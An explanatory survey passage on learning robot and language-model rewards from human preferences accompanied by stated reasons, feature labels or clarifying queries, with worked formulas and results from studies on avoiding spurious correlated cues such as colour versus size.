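*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) added a *feature query* to ordinary comparisons. A person watches two short drives by a simulated car, picks the better one, and then says which feature was most responsible for the difference. The car's reward has seven features, including speed, distance from the lane centre and distance to other cars.

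The model of the second answer resembles the Bradley-Terry model. Write Δ_f for the difference between the two drives in feature f. The person names f with probability

P(f) = exp(β·|w_f Δ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β·|wᵢ Δᵢ|)

where β measures how reliably people name the feature that contributed most. (Basu and colleagues first print the formula with the absolute value around Δ_f alone, which would make a strongly disliked feature the least likely answer. Their formula for estimating β puts it around the whole product, as here.)

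In the box example, both differences are 1. If β is 1 and neither weight is negative, the formula gives the answer "size" a probability of σ(w_size − w_colour), which is 88% for the weights (2, 0), 50% for (1, 1) and 12% for (0, 2). The model predicts the same probabilities for choosing a large blue box over a small red one. Under this model, asking a person why they chose a box is as informative as showing them a pair that separates the two cues, and it doesn't require finding such a pair.

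The robot keeps a probability for each candidate set of weights and multiplies it by the probability of each answer it receives under those weights. Suppose it starts with one third on each of the three sets above. Choosing the large red box changes nothing, because all three sets predict that choice equally well. The answer "size" moves the probabilities to 59%, 33% and 8%, and a second such answer moves them to about 75%, 24% and 1%. The robot also chooses its own questions by looking for the pair of drives whose answers should rule out the most candidates on average.

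In simulations with 20 different true rewards and up to 40 queries, the added question greatly raised the probability that the learner assigned to the true weights. Its effect on the best single guess was much smaller but still statistically significant. In a pilot with a few real users, Basu and colleagues unexpectedly found that people made the comparisons themselves more reliably when they also named a feature. The estimated β, which measures this reliability, was 1.6 for people who only compared and 5.65 for people who also named a feature. With a reward gap of 1, these values correspond to picking the better drive 83% and 99.6% of the time. The users felt that the extra question had helped them compare, but the algorithm had also given them pairs that were easier to judge because they differed in very few features.

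In the main study, ten students with at least a year of driving experience answered 20 queries of each kind. They then watched the resulting cars in ten new traffic scenes and preferred the one trained with feature-augmented queries 74% of the time. Some of this advantage may come from the extra answers that method received, since each feature-augmented query contains two questions.

The students could skip the feature question when unsure. In one simulated case, skipping raised the final probability of the true weights from 0.012 to 0.016. When the algorithm also accounted for likely skips in choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.003. Basu and colleagues had not expected this drop and could only tentatively explain it.

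### What people leave unmentioned

Basu and colleagues treat an answer as evidence about which feature contributed most and draw no firm conclusion about the rest. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also draw conclusions from the features a person leaves out. "Pragmatic" refers to the way listeners make such inferences in conversation. If someone says they chose a mushroom for its colour and shape, they imply that its weight made no difference.

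In the full version of the method, a person picks the better of two mushrooms, says which one has the better value for each feature, and describes in words which features were important. The learner treats every feature missing from the description as irrelevant. It then makes new training examples by swapping the values of these features between the two mushrooms and keeping the person's choice.

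In the box example, the description "because it is large" is used to add a second comparison, in which a large blue box beats a small red one. If the annotator picks the large red box 88% of the time, the new data imply that w_size − w_colour is also 2. Together with the original sum, this gives w_size = 2 and w_colour = 0, so the remark about size supplies the missing label about colour.

If a pair differs in m irrelevant features, the learner can swap any combination of them, which gives 2ᵐ − 1 new comparisons. A mushroom in this task has six features, so when only one matters and the other five all differ, a single answer becomes 32 training examples, including the original. Peng and colleagues considered letting irrelevant features take any value, but chose to swap only the values present in the pair. This assumes only that a feature didn't matter in this comparison, for these values.

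The training loss combines the two kinds of preference:

L = (1 − β) L_pairs + β L_features

Both parts use the Bradley-Terry model. The first applies it to whole mushrooms, and the second applies it to one feature at a time, for example by comparing the reward for one mushroom's colour with the reward for the other's. β is the second part's share, and 0.5 worked best. The method requires the total reward to be a weighted sum of separate feature rewards. It would not suit someone who prefers footballs to basketballs without caring about any particular property of balls, which is Peng and colleagues' own example.

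The formal definition of the feature questions has no option for a tie. An annotator who is indifferent to colour must still say which colour is better, which could add a small false preference. The description in words can correct for this, because the swaps then push the weight on colour back towards zero.

In simulations with perfect answers, the full method needed fewer examples than plain comparisons to find a good reward. Its advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered and the learner therefore had the most to rule out. Each part of the method also helped on its own. Peng and colleagues then tested the method on flight booking, using descriptions that an earlier study had collected from real people, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features out of eight. The full method again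 beat plain comparisons over 20 reward functions, despite the messier language.

Finally, 36 people recruited online judged mushrooms, 12 for each type of query, with 30 queries per person. Their answers produced the same ranking of methods as the simulations. A survey and a timer measured the effort:

| Compared with plain comparisons | Feature comparisons added | Feature comparisons and descriptions added |
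|---|---|---|
| Harder to describe preferences | Yes (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| More frustrating | Yes (p = 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.19) |
| Slower | Yes (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.41) |

Peng and colleagues conclude that describing what matters is more natural than rating every feature. However, the last group reported less trouble than the middle group, even though it had the most work, rating every feature and also writing descriptions. Writing a reason first may make the rest easier, but with 12 different people in each group, the difference could also be chance. Participants also learned to calculate a mushroom's score from a reward function they were given, rather than judging by their own tastes. The study therefore shows that people can pass on reasons they are given, but it doesn't test whether they can identify their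 own.

### From a feature list to ordinary language

Both methods need a list of features that the robot can measure and the person can understand. With language, people can in principle describe features outside any such list. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), ten users gave a robot arm either plain choices or remarks about how its movement should change. After 20 rounds, they rated the best trajectory under each learned reward, and the rewards learned from language scored 23.9% higher on average. Users found language more efficient but less convenient than plain choices.

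Hwang and colleagues combine free-form reasons with choices in a method called ReCouPLe. A language model, T5, turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. T5 stays fixed during training, while a separate network learns to turn each trajectory τ into a vector φ(τ) of the same length. The reward is r(τ) = φ(τ) · θ.

The method then splits φ(τ) into a part that lies along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

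φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ. In a two-dimensional example, let the task be θ = (1, 1) and the reason ψ = (1, 0). The network maps trajectory A to (2, 3) and trajectory B to (1, 1), and the person prefers A. A's reward of 5 is the sum of 2 along the reason and 3 orthogonal to it, while B's reward of 2 is the sum of 1 and 1.

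Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of several losses. The *reason loss* is the usual Bradley-Terry loss computed from r∥ alone, so the stated reason has to explain the choice by itself. In the example, the difference in r∥ is 1, so the loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31.

A second loss, which has two variants, keeps features the person didn't name from explaining the choice. D∥ and D⊥ denote how much higher the preferred trajectory scores than the other trajectory on each part of the reward.

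- The *equality* variant adds D⊥², so the two trajectories should have the same reward apart from the reason. In the example D⊥ is 2 and the penalty is 4.
- The *inequality* variant adds −log σ(D∥ − D⊥), which is small when the reason contributes more than the rest, plus an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the total, −log σ(D∥ + D⊥). In the example these come to 1.31 and 0.05.

Suppose training moves A's vector to (4, 1). Then D∥ is 3 and D⊥ is 0, so the equality penalty is zero and the other losses are close to zero.

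The last loss, the *ratio regulariser*, computes the share |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥|) for a trajectory and penalises any excess over a chosen limit α. This is meant to stop the network from putting the whole reward along the reason and discarding everything else it might need for the task. A's share rises from 0.4 before training to 0.8 after it, so with a limit of 0.5 the penalty would rise from zero to 0.3. The designer sets the weights of this loss and the second one.

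### How "larger" comes to mean size

This calculation doesn't tie the word "larger" to size. T5 gives the reason a fixed direction, but the trajectory network has to learn from the data what to place along it. If every training scene shows a large red cube and a small blue one, a network that places redness along "larger" satisfies all the losses as well as one that places size there. Basu and Peng avoid this problem because "size" is already a measurement in their lists. A learner can use a reason in free language only if it can connect the words to what the robot senses, and concept teaching provides a way to do that.

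ReCouPLe gets the connection from training on several tasks at once. Hwang and colleagues built four simulated tasks in which a robot arm must pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always red when the arm picks or pulls and always blue when it pushes or places. The reason given is "the cube is larger" in every task, so the same direction has to work for all of them. A direction that tracked redness would fit picking but fail at placing, while one that tracked size would fit both. The network might still recognise the task from the scene and favour a different colour in each, so the shared reason helps the network learn size but doesn't guarantee it. The reason marks the tasks as sharing one cause, and in this respect ReCouPLe resembles the invariance methods, which look for cues that work in every environment.

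The tests swapped the colours. The table gives the share of pairs in which the learned reward ranked the right trajectory higher, averaged over the tasks. Each method was trained on all the tasks jointly. The second row is an adaptation of Peng and colleagues' method, which also trains the network to score trajectories on the reason but doesn't restrict what the reward can use.

| Method | Two tasks, numerical input | Four tasks, numerical input | Two tasks, images | Four tasks, images |
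|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 71.0% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| Reason as an extra training target | 71.0% | 85.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 88.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| ReCouPLe, inequality | 72.0% | 81.9% | 68.0% | 98.5% |

The gains are large with images, where every pixel of the cube carries colour. With numerical input and four tasks, the better variant gains less than two percentage points over training without reasons, and the other variant does worse than that baseline. The first row also shows how much training on more varied tasks can help, even without reasons. Every method had the words "larger cube" in its task description, so the words alone were not enough.

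With four tasks and numerical input, removing the equality penalty lowered the method's accuracy from 87.8% to 74.5%, which is worse than using no reasons. Removing the ratio regulariser as well lowered it only to 73.0%, and made no difference with two tasks. These results support the equality penalty far more than the regulariser, though Hwang and colleagues credit both for the method's robustness.

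More comparisons helped, as long as they came with reasons. For the picking task, in the two-task setting with numerical input, accuracy after the colour swap was as follows:

| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 57.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Reason as an extra training target | 54.0% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 73.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 91.3% |

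Two hundred comparisons with reasons did better than 2,000 without. Hwang and colleagues describe the other methods as hitting a ceiling, though both were still improving at the largest dataset size. The pattern was less regular in the placing task, where ReCouPLe fell from 94% to 92% as the number of comparisons rose from 1,000 to 2,000.

Annotators may not have to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the 1,000 comparisons per task came with a reason, accuracy was 78.3% for picking and 94.0% for placing, compared with 82.0% and 94.0% when all of them did. Comparisons without a reason contributed only the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Using 16 paraphrases of the reason for each task instead of a single sentence raised the equality variant's accuracy slightly, to 86.7% for picking and 96.7% for placing, even though some paraphrases mentioned the misleading cue, as in "red cube is larger".

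Hwang and colleagues also used tasks from the Meta-World benchmark to test whether the benefit of reasons carries over to a new task. The arm learned to push a puck, to push it around a wall, and to pick it up and place it beyond a wall, with 2,000 comparisons for each task. They then tested the reward on picking and placing with no wall. Without reasons, its accuracy was 54.7%, close to guessing. The equality variant reached 66.3% and the inequality variant 62.7%. With 100 test pairs per task, a single run has a sampling error of about five percentage points, so this is modest evidence of transfer. The policies trained on these rewards ranked in roughly the same order as the reward accuracies. Across the Meta-World tasks, the correlation between accuracy under changed conditions and the final policy's success was 0.92, whereas Tien and colleagues had found that accuracy under *unchanged*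 conditions could be badly misleading.

None of the reasons came from people. In the cube tasks, every explained pair came with the same sentence or a paraphrase of it. In Meta-World, a program calculated how much each part of the true reward contributed to the preferred trajectory's lead, then picked a reason at random, with larger contributions more likely to be picked. If "lifts puck cleanly" contributed 2 and "finishes at goal spot" contributed 1, and these were the only possible reasons, the program would give the first 73% of the time. The program sometimes gives a secondary reason, but its choices are always based on the exact true reward. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real rationales may be noisy or costly.

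### Predicting a reason without relying on it

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used reasons from people. Annotators watched 350 pairs of drives by a simulated off-road robot and ticked tags such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness" for the drive they preferred in each pair. A neural network summarises each drive and uses the summary to produce two separate outputs, the reward and a prediction of the tags. The researchers hope that learning to predict the tags will make the summary, and so the reward, reflect what people care about.

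This method uses reasons much more loosely than ReCouPLe does, because the network can predict "safe clearance" correctly and still base the reward on something else in the summary. Nayak and colleagues compared the method with simple *regularisation*, a penalty on step-by-step rewards that are large or change abruptly. They then trained the robot on its task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. Three annotators who didn't know which policy was which chose between matched drives.

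| Training of the learned reward | Success at 0.1 | Success at 0.2 | Chosen by annotators at 0.1 | Chosen by annotators at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| With reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| With regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to preferences worked better than preferences alone, most clearly in the annotators' choices. But regularisation, which uses no human input, did at least as well alone, and adding reasons to it helped in one setting and hurt in the other. Robots trained with both stayed farthest from obstacles at the heavier weight, but only slightly farther than robots trained with regularisation alone. Nayak and colleagues accept that regularisation is a strong alternative. Their experiment also didn't include a cue that was correlated with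 the preferred behaviour in training but not afterwards, so it provides little evidence about whether tags protect against correlated cues. The cube tests provide some, because there too the method that uses the reason as an extra target usually did worse than the equality variant, which restricts the reward itself.

### Rewards that can use only named concepts

A stricter way to make a reward rely on stated features is to leave it nothing else to use. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, do this for language models. Their reward model first scores an answer y to a prompt x on ten concepts, among them helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and verbosity. The reward is then

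r(x, y) = w(x) · c(x, y)

where c holds the concept scores and w their weights, which depend on the prompt. Truthfulness might count heavily for a medical question and less for a limerick. The scores form a *bottleneck*, since all information about the answer has to pass through them. Anyone auditing the model can look up how much weight it puts on verbosity, for example, and so see a bias towards long answers that an ordinary reward model would hide.

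Training the bottleneck takes a new kind of label, stating which of two answers is better on a particular concept. With ten concepts, every pair of answers needs ten such labels on top of the overall preference, so Laguna and colleagues have the model choose which to buy. In each round it acquires 320 labels, each for one concept on one pair, and then retrains. The rule that worked best picks the labels with the greatest *expected information gain*:

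gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50/50 prediction and zero for a certain one. The averages run over versions of the model that are all plausible given the data so far. (Laguna and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which would never give a positive score.)

Suppose one version of the model gives the first answer a 90% chance of being the more truthful, and another gives it a 10% chance. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each version's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the expected information gain from a label is 0.53 bits. If both versions give 50%, the gain is zero. Their agreement suggests that the comparison is a toss-up, which a label would do little to resolve.

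Laguna and colleagues compared information gain with random choice and two other rules on UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. Requesting the labels with the highest predicted variance was not clearly better than choosing at random. A rule that also considered how much each concept affected the reward came second to information gain. Information gain raised accuracy on the concepts fastest, which made the reward model more readable, but accuracy on overall preferences was about the same under every rule.

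GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied the concept labels, and Laguna and colleagues computed the overall preferences as a weighted sum of the same ten concepts. This ensured that the bottleneck contained everything that mattered, which isn't guaranteed with real preferences. The concept scores can also pick up correlated cues, so, as with the cubes, a score may not measure what its name suggests. If the answers labelled more helpful are usually longer, the helpfulness score may come to measure length, and the weight on verbosity won't show that length is being rewarded.

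Developers of language models can use reasons more simply, to sort the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports two findings from initial experiments. Mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn spurious cues such as text format. Stating beforehand what each preference was about improved the labels that language models gave and helped the developers keep conflicting preferences apart.

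### When the stated reason is incomplete

People often have more than one reason and give only the main one. Suppose someone choosing a toy box gives size a weight of 2 and sturdiness a weight of 1. Offered a large sturdy box and a small flimsy one, they pick the first about 95% of the time, since σ(3) is about 0.95. When they explain their choice, they say the box is larger.

Under Peng and colleagues' rule, sturdiness is now irrelevant. The learner swaps the boxes' sturdiness and adds an example in which a large flimsy box beats a small sturdy one as reliably as in the original comparison, but this person would choose the large flimsy box only 73% of the time. The weights that fit both comparisons are 3 for size, which is too high, and zero for sturdiness, which is too low. The more cautious form of swapping leads to the same error.

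Basu and colleagues' model can recover both weights, but only if the person varies their answers. With β at 1, someone with these weights should name size 73% of the time and sturdiness 27% of the time. The learner could then infer that the weights add up to 3 and differ by 1. If a more consistent person named size every time, the learner would give sturdiness no credit.

ReCouPLe's equality penalty pushes r⊥, the part of the reward at right angles to the reason, towards the same value for both boxes in the pair. Hwang and colleagues describe r⊥ as holding any task-relevant information the reason overlooks, but under this penalty it can keep only what the two boxes have in common, such as being within the robot's reach, and it loses the difference in sturdiness. If the person names sturdiness in another comparison, that comparison trains the network to reward it, while the penalty on the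 size comparison works against this.

The inequality variant also pushes D⊥ toward zero, but less strongly. For a given D∥, the sum of −log σ(D∥ − D⊥) and −log σ(D∥ + D⊥) doesn't change when D⊥ changes sign, and it is smallest when D⊥ is zero. In the sturdiness example, D∥ should be 2 and D⊥ should be 1. Keeping the correct D⊥ adds about 0.11 to the loss, compared with 1 under the equality penalty (before either is weighted), so evidence from other comparisons can more easily keep sturdiness in the reward. Hwang and colleagues accordingly recommend the inequality variant when people have many different reasons. They support this with a test in which the Meta-World pushing tasks had several possible reasons and a misleading background colour. After they swapped the colours, the inequality variant scored 79.3% and 90.0% on the two tasks, against 71.3% and 76.0% for the equality variant.

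In these comparisons, sturdiness and colour both accompany the preferred box, and the annotator mentions neither. A learner that allows for unmentioned reasons may therefore rely on colour as well as sturdiness, while one that ignores unmentioned features ignores both. To tell the two apart, the learner needs an explicit statement that colour is irrelevant. Peng and colleagues chose not to ask for such statements, partly because the list of irrelevant features could be very long.

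## The view that the learner should ask questions that separate correlated cues

An annotator can give a reason only if they know it and remember to mention it. Other researchers prefer to show the annotator a scene that separates the correlated cues and record the choice. For example, someone who needs storage chooses a large blue box over a small red one, whether or not they can explain why. In causal inference, such a question counts as an *intervention* because whoever sets up the scene chooses the colour, so colour no longer correlates with size.

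A question is a *disambiguating query* if rival explanations of the data predict different answers to it. Expected information gain, the rule that the concept-bottleneck model used to pick labels, can find such questions. For example, the weights for size and colour might be (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2), each with a probability of one third. All three make the same prediction about the original pair of boxes, so asking about that pair has a gain of zero. If the choice is between a large blue box and a small red one, the predicted chances that the large blue box is preferred are 88%, 50% and 12%. The average prediction, 50%, has an entropy of 1 bit, and the three predictions have an average entropy of 0.68 bits, so the gain is the difference, 0.32 bits.

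If the annotator never makes mistakes and only one of the cues can matter, a single answer shows which one it is. If the annotator makes mistakes 12% of the time, five choices of the large blue box in a row raise the probability of (2, 0) from 33% to 94%. Under Basu and colleagues' model, the spoken answer "size" raised that probability just as much, but the comparison doesn't depend on people's insight into their own reasons. To set up the comparison, though, someone has to already suspect that colour matters and be able to produce a large blue box.

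### The brake light

The idea has a precedent in imitation learning. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict an expert's actions from what the expert could see, without using a reward function. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car that learns to drive this way from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy can predict braking well from the light, so it learns to brake only when the light is already on. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to attend to pedestrians instead, and it drives well. Tien and colleagues later studied the same kind of confusion in learned rewards.

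De Haan and colleagues treat it as the telltale symptom when a policy performs worse after being given more information. They cite an earlier experiment in a near-photorealistic driving game, in which one policy also received the car's recent positions. It predicted the expert's actions on held-out data better than a policy without them, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy. In their own tests, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs of five simulated tasks. The policies still predicted held-out actions almost perfectly, but they needed many more demonstrations to perform well or failed altogether.

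De Haan and colleagues also checked whether a standard test on the recorded data could expose the false cue. The test asks whether an input still helps to predict the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way up a hill, the results were as follows:

| Input | Information about the action | The same, given the previous state and action |
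|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Second true cause | 0.707 bits | 0.019 bits |
| False cue | 0.654 bits | 0.027 bits |

All three inputs look irrelevant in the last column, though the false cue looks slightly more relevant than the real causes. The test fails because the car's previous state and action completely determine its current state, so the current state adds no information. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the learner has to intervene.

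Their method first trains a single network to imitate the expert from any subset of the inputs. In each training step, a random mask G hides some inputs, and the network predicts the action from the rest. This produces a whole family of policies π_G, one for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs. The learner then runs a mixture of these policies, which reaches states that the expert's own driving would not, such as a pedestrian ahead with the brake light off. It scores each state X by how much the policies disagree there:

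D(X) = average over G of KL(π_G(X) ‖ π_mix(X))

Here π_mix is the average of the policies' predictions, and the score equals the expected information gain. Suppose the policy that uses the pedestrian as input would brake with 95% probability, and the policy that uses the light would brake with 5%. The average is 50%, and the score is 0.71 bits. In the expert's recordings, both policies give braking a 95% probability, and the score is zero. The learner asks the expert what to do in the highest-scoring states and favours the subsets of inputs whose policies match the answers. They summarised the video game Pong in 30 numbers, which have over a billion subsets, so they estimate a separate score for each input.

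If no expert is available, the learner can make trial runs. It lets the policies act, records the total reward of each run, and keeps the inputs that go with high reward. In MountainCar and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, both procedures identified the true causes. After tens of episodes of trial runs, the learner performed almost as well as it did without the false cue, while expert queries closed only part of the gap. Expert queries still compared well with DAgger, a common method that asks the expert about states the learner runs into. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

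In the three Atari games, trial runs worked but expert queries did not. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with an expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. Unless a person rates every run, reward learning can use only the less effective method, expert queries, because trial runs require the very score that a reward learner is trying to find.

The method also needs inputs that can vary one at a time. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's three inputs, so that each one mixed causes with the false cue, the reward after 20 expert queries was −165, compared with −140 for the original inputs. A question can separate colour from size only if the learner represents them separately, which is a reason to teach the learner concepts before it asks questions.

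Later work on causal confusion has often tried to solve the problem without having the learner ask questions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues had added the false cue to simplified environments themselves. It addresses one common cue, the expert's previous action, and learns from recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary only the system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their procedure never hides an input that influences the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to guide the policy towards relevant inputs.

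### Choosing among recorded attempts

Chen and colleagues applied query selection to reward confusion, and they believe their method was the first to address the problem in preference learning. Three of their six grid-world tasks use the glass of water that is calm whenever the agent stands still. The other three rely on a change between training and testing. In *Fetch*, the agent must pick up a key. Most keys are yellow in training and most other objects are not, while in testing every colour is equally common. In *Go to Door* the right door is usually in the upper wall during training, and in *Lava-Position* the goal is usually in one particular cell. The misleading arrangement occurs in 90% of the training environments, so the other 10% contain the evidence that could correct the learner.

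Their method, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), keeps a ranked list of recorded attempts. In each round, it picks the attempt whose place in the ranking should reveal most about the reward. It estimates this with a Bayesian neural network, which holds a range of plausible values for each weight. A person then compares the new attempt with a few others until its place is clear. Attempts that are equally good share a place.

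Once the person has placed an attempt in the list, its position shows how it compares with every other attempt there. A full list of 30 attempts without ties implies 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 comparisons, most of which nobody had to make. Suppose the list contains many successful attempts that end in calm water, and the person now places one that also ends in calm water but in which the agent stopped halfway. It ranks below all the successful ones, so a few answers produce many comparisons in which calm water can't explain the difference.

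Chen and colleagues compared IMPEC with ordinary preference learning from randomly chosen pairs and with two established rules for choosing queries. One rule picks the pair with the greatest information gain, and the other, volume removal, picks the pair whose answer should rule out the most candidate weights. Each method could use up to 300 answers, or 600 for Lava-Position and Go to Door. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the true return over five runs.

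| Task | Random pairs | Information gain on pairs | Volume removal | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 7.3 ± 10.0 | 14.7 ± 8.4 | 18.1 ± 2.2 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 5.3 ± 6.8 | 4.1 ± 6.0 | 11.8 ± 2.8 |
| Lava | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 13.3 ± 8.4 | 9.8 ± 9.4 | 17.7 ± 2.0 |
| Lava-Position | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 3.6 ± 1.5 | 4.7 ± 2.5 | 7.2 ± 2.2 |
| Fetch | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 9.9 ± 2.5 | 10.8 ± 1.5 | 11.5 ± 1.2 |
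| Go to Door | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 1.7 ± 0.7 | 1.7 ± 0.5 |

IMPEC has the highest average in five tasks, but the statistical evidence is not particularly strong, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The p-value against random pairs is 0.01 for Lava-Position, between 0.08 and 0.10 for the three tasks with the glass of water, and well above 0.10 for Fetch and Go to Door. In a larger test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and random pairs failed six times (p = 0.082). With 900 random pairs, some runs still failed, but with 1,500 the results were about as steady as IMPEC's.

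The standard query rules did no better than random pairs. In the larger test, information gain without the ranking also failed six times out of 25. One likely reason is that information gain measures the model's own uncertainty. If every plausible version of the network already rewards calm water, their predictions agree about an agent that stands still in the wrong place, and the question that would expose the error has an expected gain of zero. *Selective Tie Learning* similarly observes that active methods usually select comparisons to save annotation or reduce uncertainty, and seldom to remove a false cue.

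IMPEC also chooses only among attempts already recorded, so it can't help if the cues always vary together in them. Chen and colleagues also kept the noise in the answers low, and they acknowledge that the method may be sensitive to mistakes, since one wrong answer can misplace an attempt relative to many others.

### Changing the scene

When the recordings don't contain a pair of trajectories that separates the cues, the learner can create one. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) searches for a scene and a pair of trajectories together. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the reward weights, draws a varied sample from it, and works out the best trajectory for each set of weights. It then computes the information gain for every pair of these trajectories. An outer search repeats this in different scenes and keeps the scene and pair with the greatest gain.

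With one large red box and one small blue box, a reward for size and a reward for redness lead to the same trajectory, so these boxes can't help the learner tell the two rewards apart. If the search can repaint the boxes, it will produce a large blue box and a small red one, for which the two rewards lead to different trajectories. In the experiments, the search could change the wind in a lunar-landing game, the positions of objects on a table, or the terrain along a delivery robot's route. Tung and colleagues report that the method produced more accurate rewards than existing query methods did, and that users found it less mentally demanding. A designer still has to decide what the search may change, and it can't repaint the boxes if the designer leaves out colour.

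*Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) starts with a robot that learned to fetch mugs in a factory where all the mugs were ceramic or metal. The robot crashes when its owner asks for a glass mug. The owner sees the crash but can't tell whether the mug's material, its position or the coffee table caused it.

The owner first demonstrates the right movement. The robot then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made its existing policy move in nearly the same way:

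minimise the number of changed concepts, subject to |aₜ_cf − aₜ_h| < ε at every time step t

Here aₜ_h is the owner's action, aₜ_cf is the policy's action in the edited scene, and ε is a small tolerance. If swapping glass for ceramic is enough, the robot shows the owner what it would have done with a ceramic mug. This is a *counterfactual demonstration*, in which only one aspect of the scene has changed. The robot then asks whether the mug's material should matter. If the owner says no, the robot copies the owner's demonstration into scenes with every material it knows, keeping the actions the same, and trains on the copies. In one test environment objects came in 81 colours, so a single demonstration and the statement that colour is irrelevant could cover them all. If the owner considers the glass object a cup and wants only mugs, they say yes, and the robot makes no copies.

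The edit is an intervention on the robot's policy, so it shows what the policy relies on, but the owner still has to label whether the concept is relevant to what they want. They judge only one concept, after seeing the difference it makes. This is much easier than listing all the relevant concepts, as a pilot with five people suggested. Peng and colleagues asked them which concepts mattered for a task, and none identified the right set at a rate above chance. Two listed too many concepts because they weren't sure how each one would affect the robot. The other three listed too few. For example, when the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they named the target's colour but not its shape, because they assumed the target would be a pan.

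In the main study, 20 people gave 240 responses to failures in three simulated environments. They first saw only the failure and said which concept had caused it, then saw a counterfactual demonstration and answered again. Their second answers were significantly more accurate in every environment (p < 0.001), and the improvement was greatest in the environment with the most shapes and colours. The study's design accounts for some of the improvement, because the counterfactual shows the changed concept and everyone was answering for the second time.

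It is harder to tell whether the concept *should* matter. Peng and colleagues assigned each task a goal, such as going to any object or only to the blue one. When the goal did depend on the changed concept, participants recognised this 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, the method would use many edited examples to train the robot to ignore something its user cares about. The participants were given their goals, so the study doesn't show how well people judge relevance for goals of their own.

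More accurate answers led to better policies after retraining, but this test was partly simulated. A program supplied the demonstrations. In each environment, Peng and colleagues edited the correct concept as often as participants had identified it, and a random one the rest of the time. The method requires a list of concepts, software that can edit each of them in an image, and an exhaustive search through the edits. It treats a concept as irrelevant either for one particular change or for all changes, so it cannot express that blue and green are fine but red is not.

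### Asking about what the teacher neglected

A cue can also mislead because a teacher overlooked something. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about the laptop. The distance to the laptop then varies widely across the demonstrations, just as it would if the person didn't care about the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) propose Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ) for such cases in *Robots That Know What to Ask*.

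They give each feature its own *rationality* βᵢ, a number that expresses how carefully the teacher attended to it. The probability of a demonstration ξ becomes

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + βₖwₖφₖ(ξ))

Each weight w appears only in a product with its rationality β. A teacher who cares about the laptop but never thinks of it (w = 2, β = 0) therefore produces the same demonstrations as one who thinks of it but doesn't care about it (w = 0, β = 1). More demonstrations of the same kind would determine only the product, so they couldn't distinguish the two teachers.

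ASQ looks for features that the teacher may have neglected by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. How much variation suggests neglect depends on the feature, so Merker and colleagues first simulate teachers who attend to each possible combination of features. For each feature, they record the variance across ten demonstrations when the simulated teachers attend to it and when they ignore it, then fit a chi-squared distribution, called a *reference distribution*, to each set of results. If the observed variance in laptop distance is four times as likely under neglect as under attention, and both were equally likely beforehand, the probability of neglect is 80%. A language model removes features that don't matter for the task, so the robot doesn't ask about an apple on the table.

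The robot then names the feature it is unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for a few more demonstrations that focus on it. Merker and colleagues describe this as a causal intervention on the teacher's attention. If the person now consistently keeps the cup away from the laptop, the earlier variation was an oversight.

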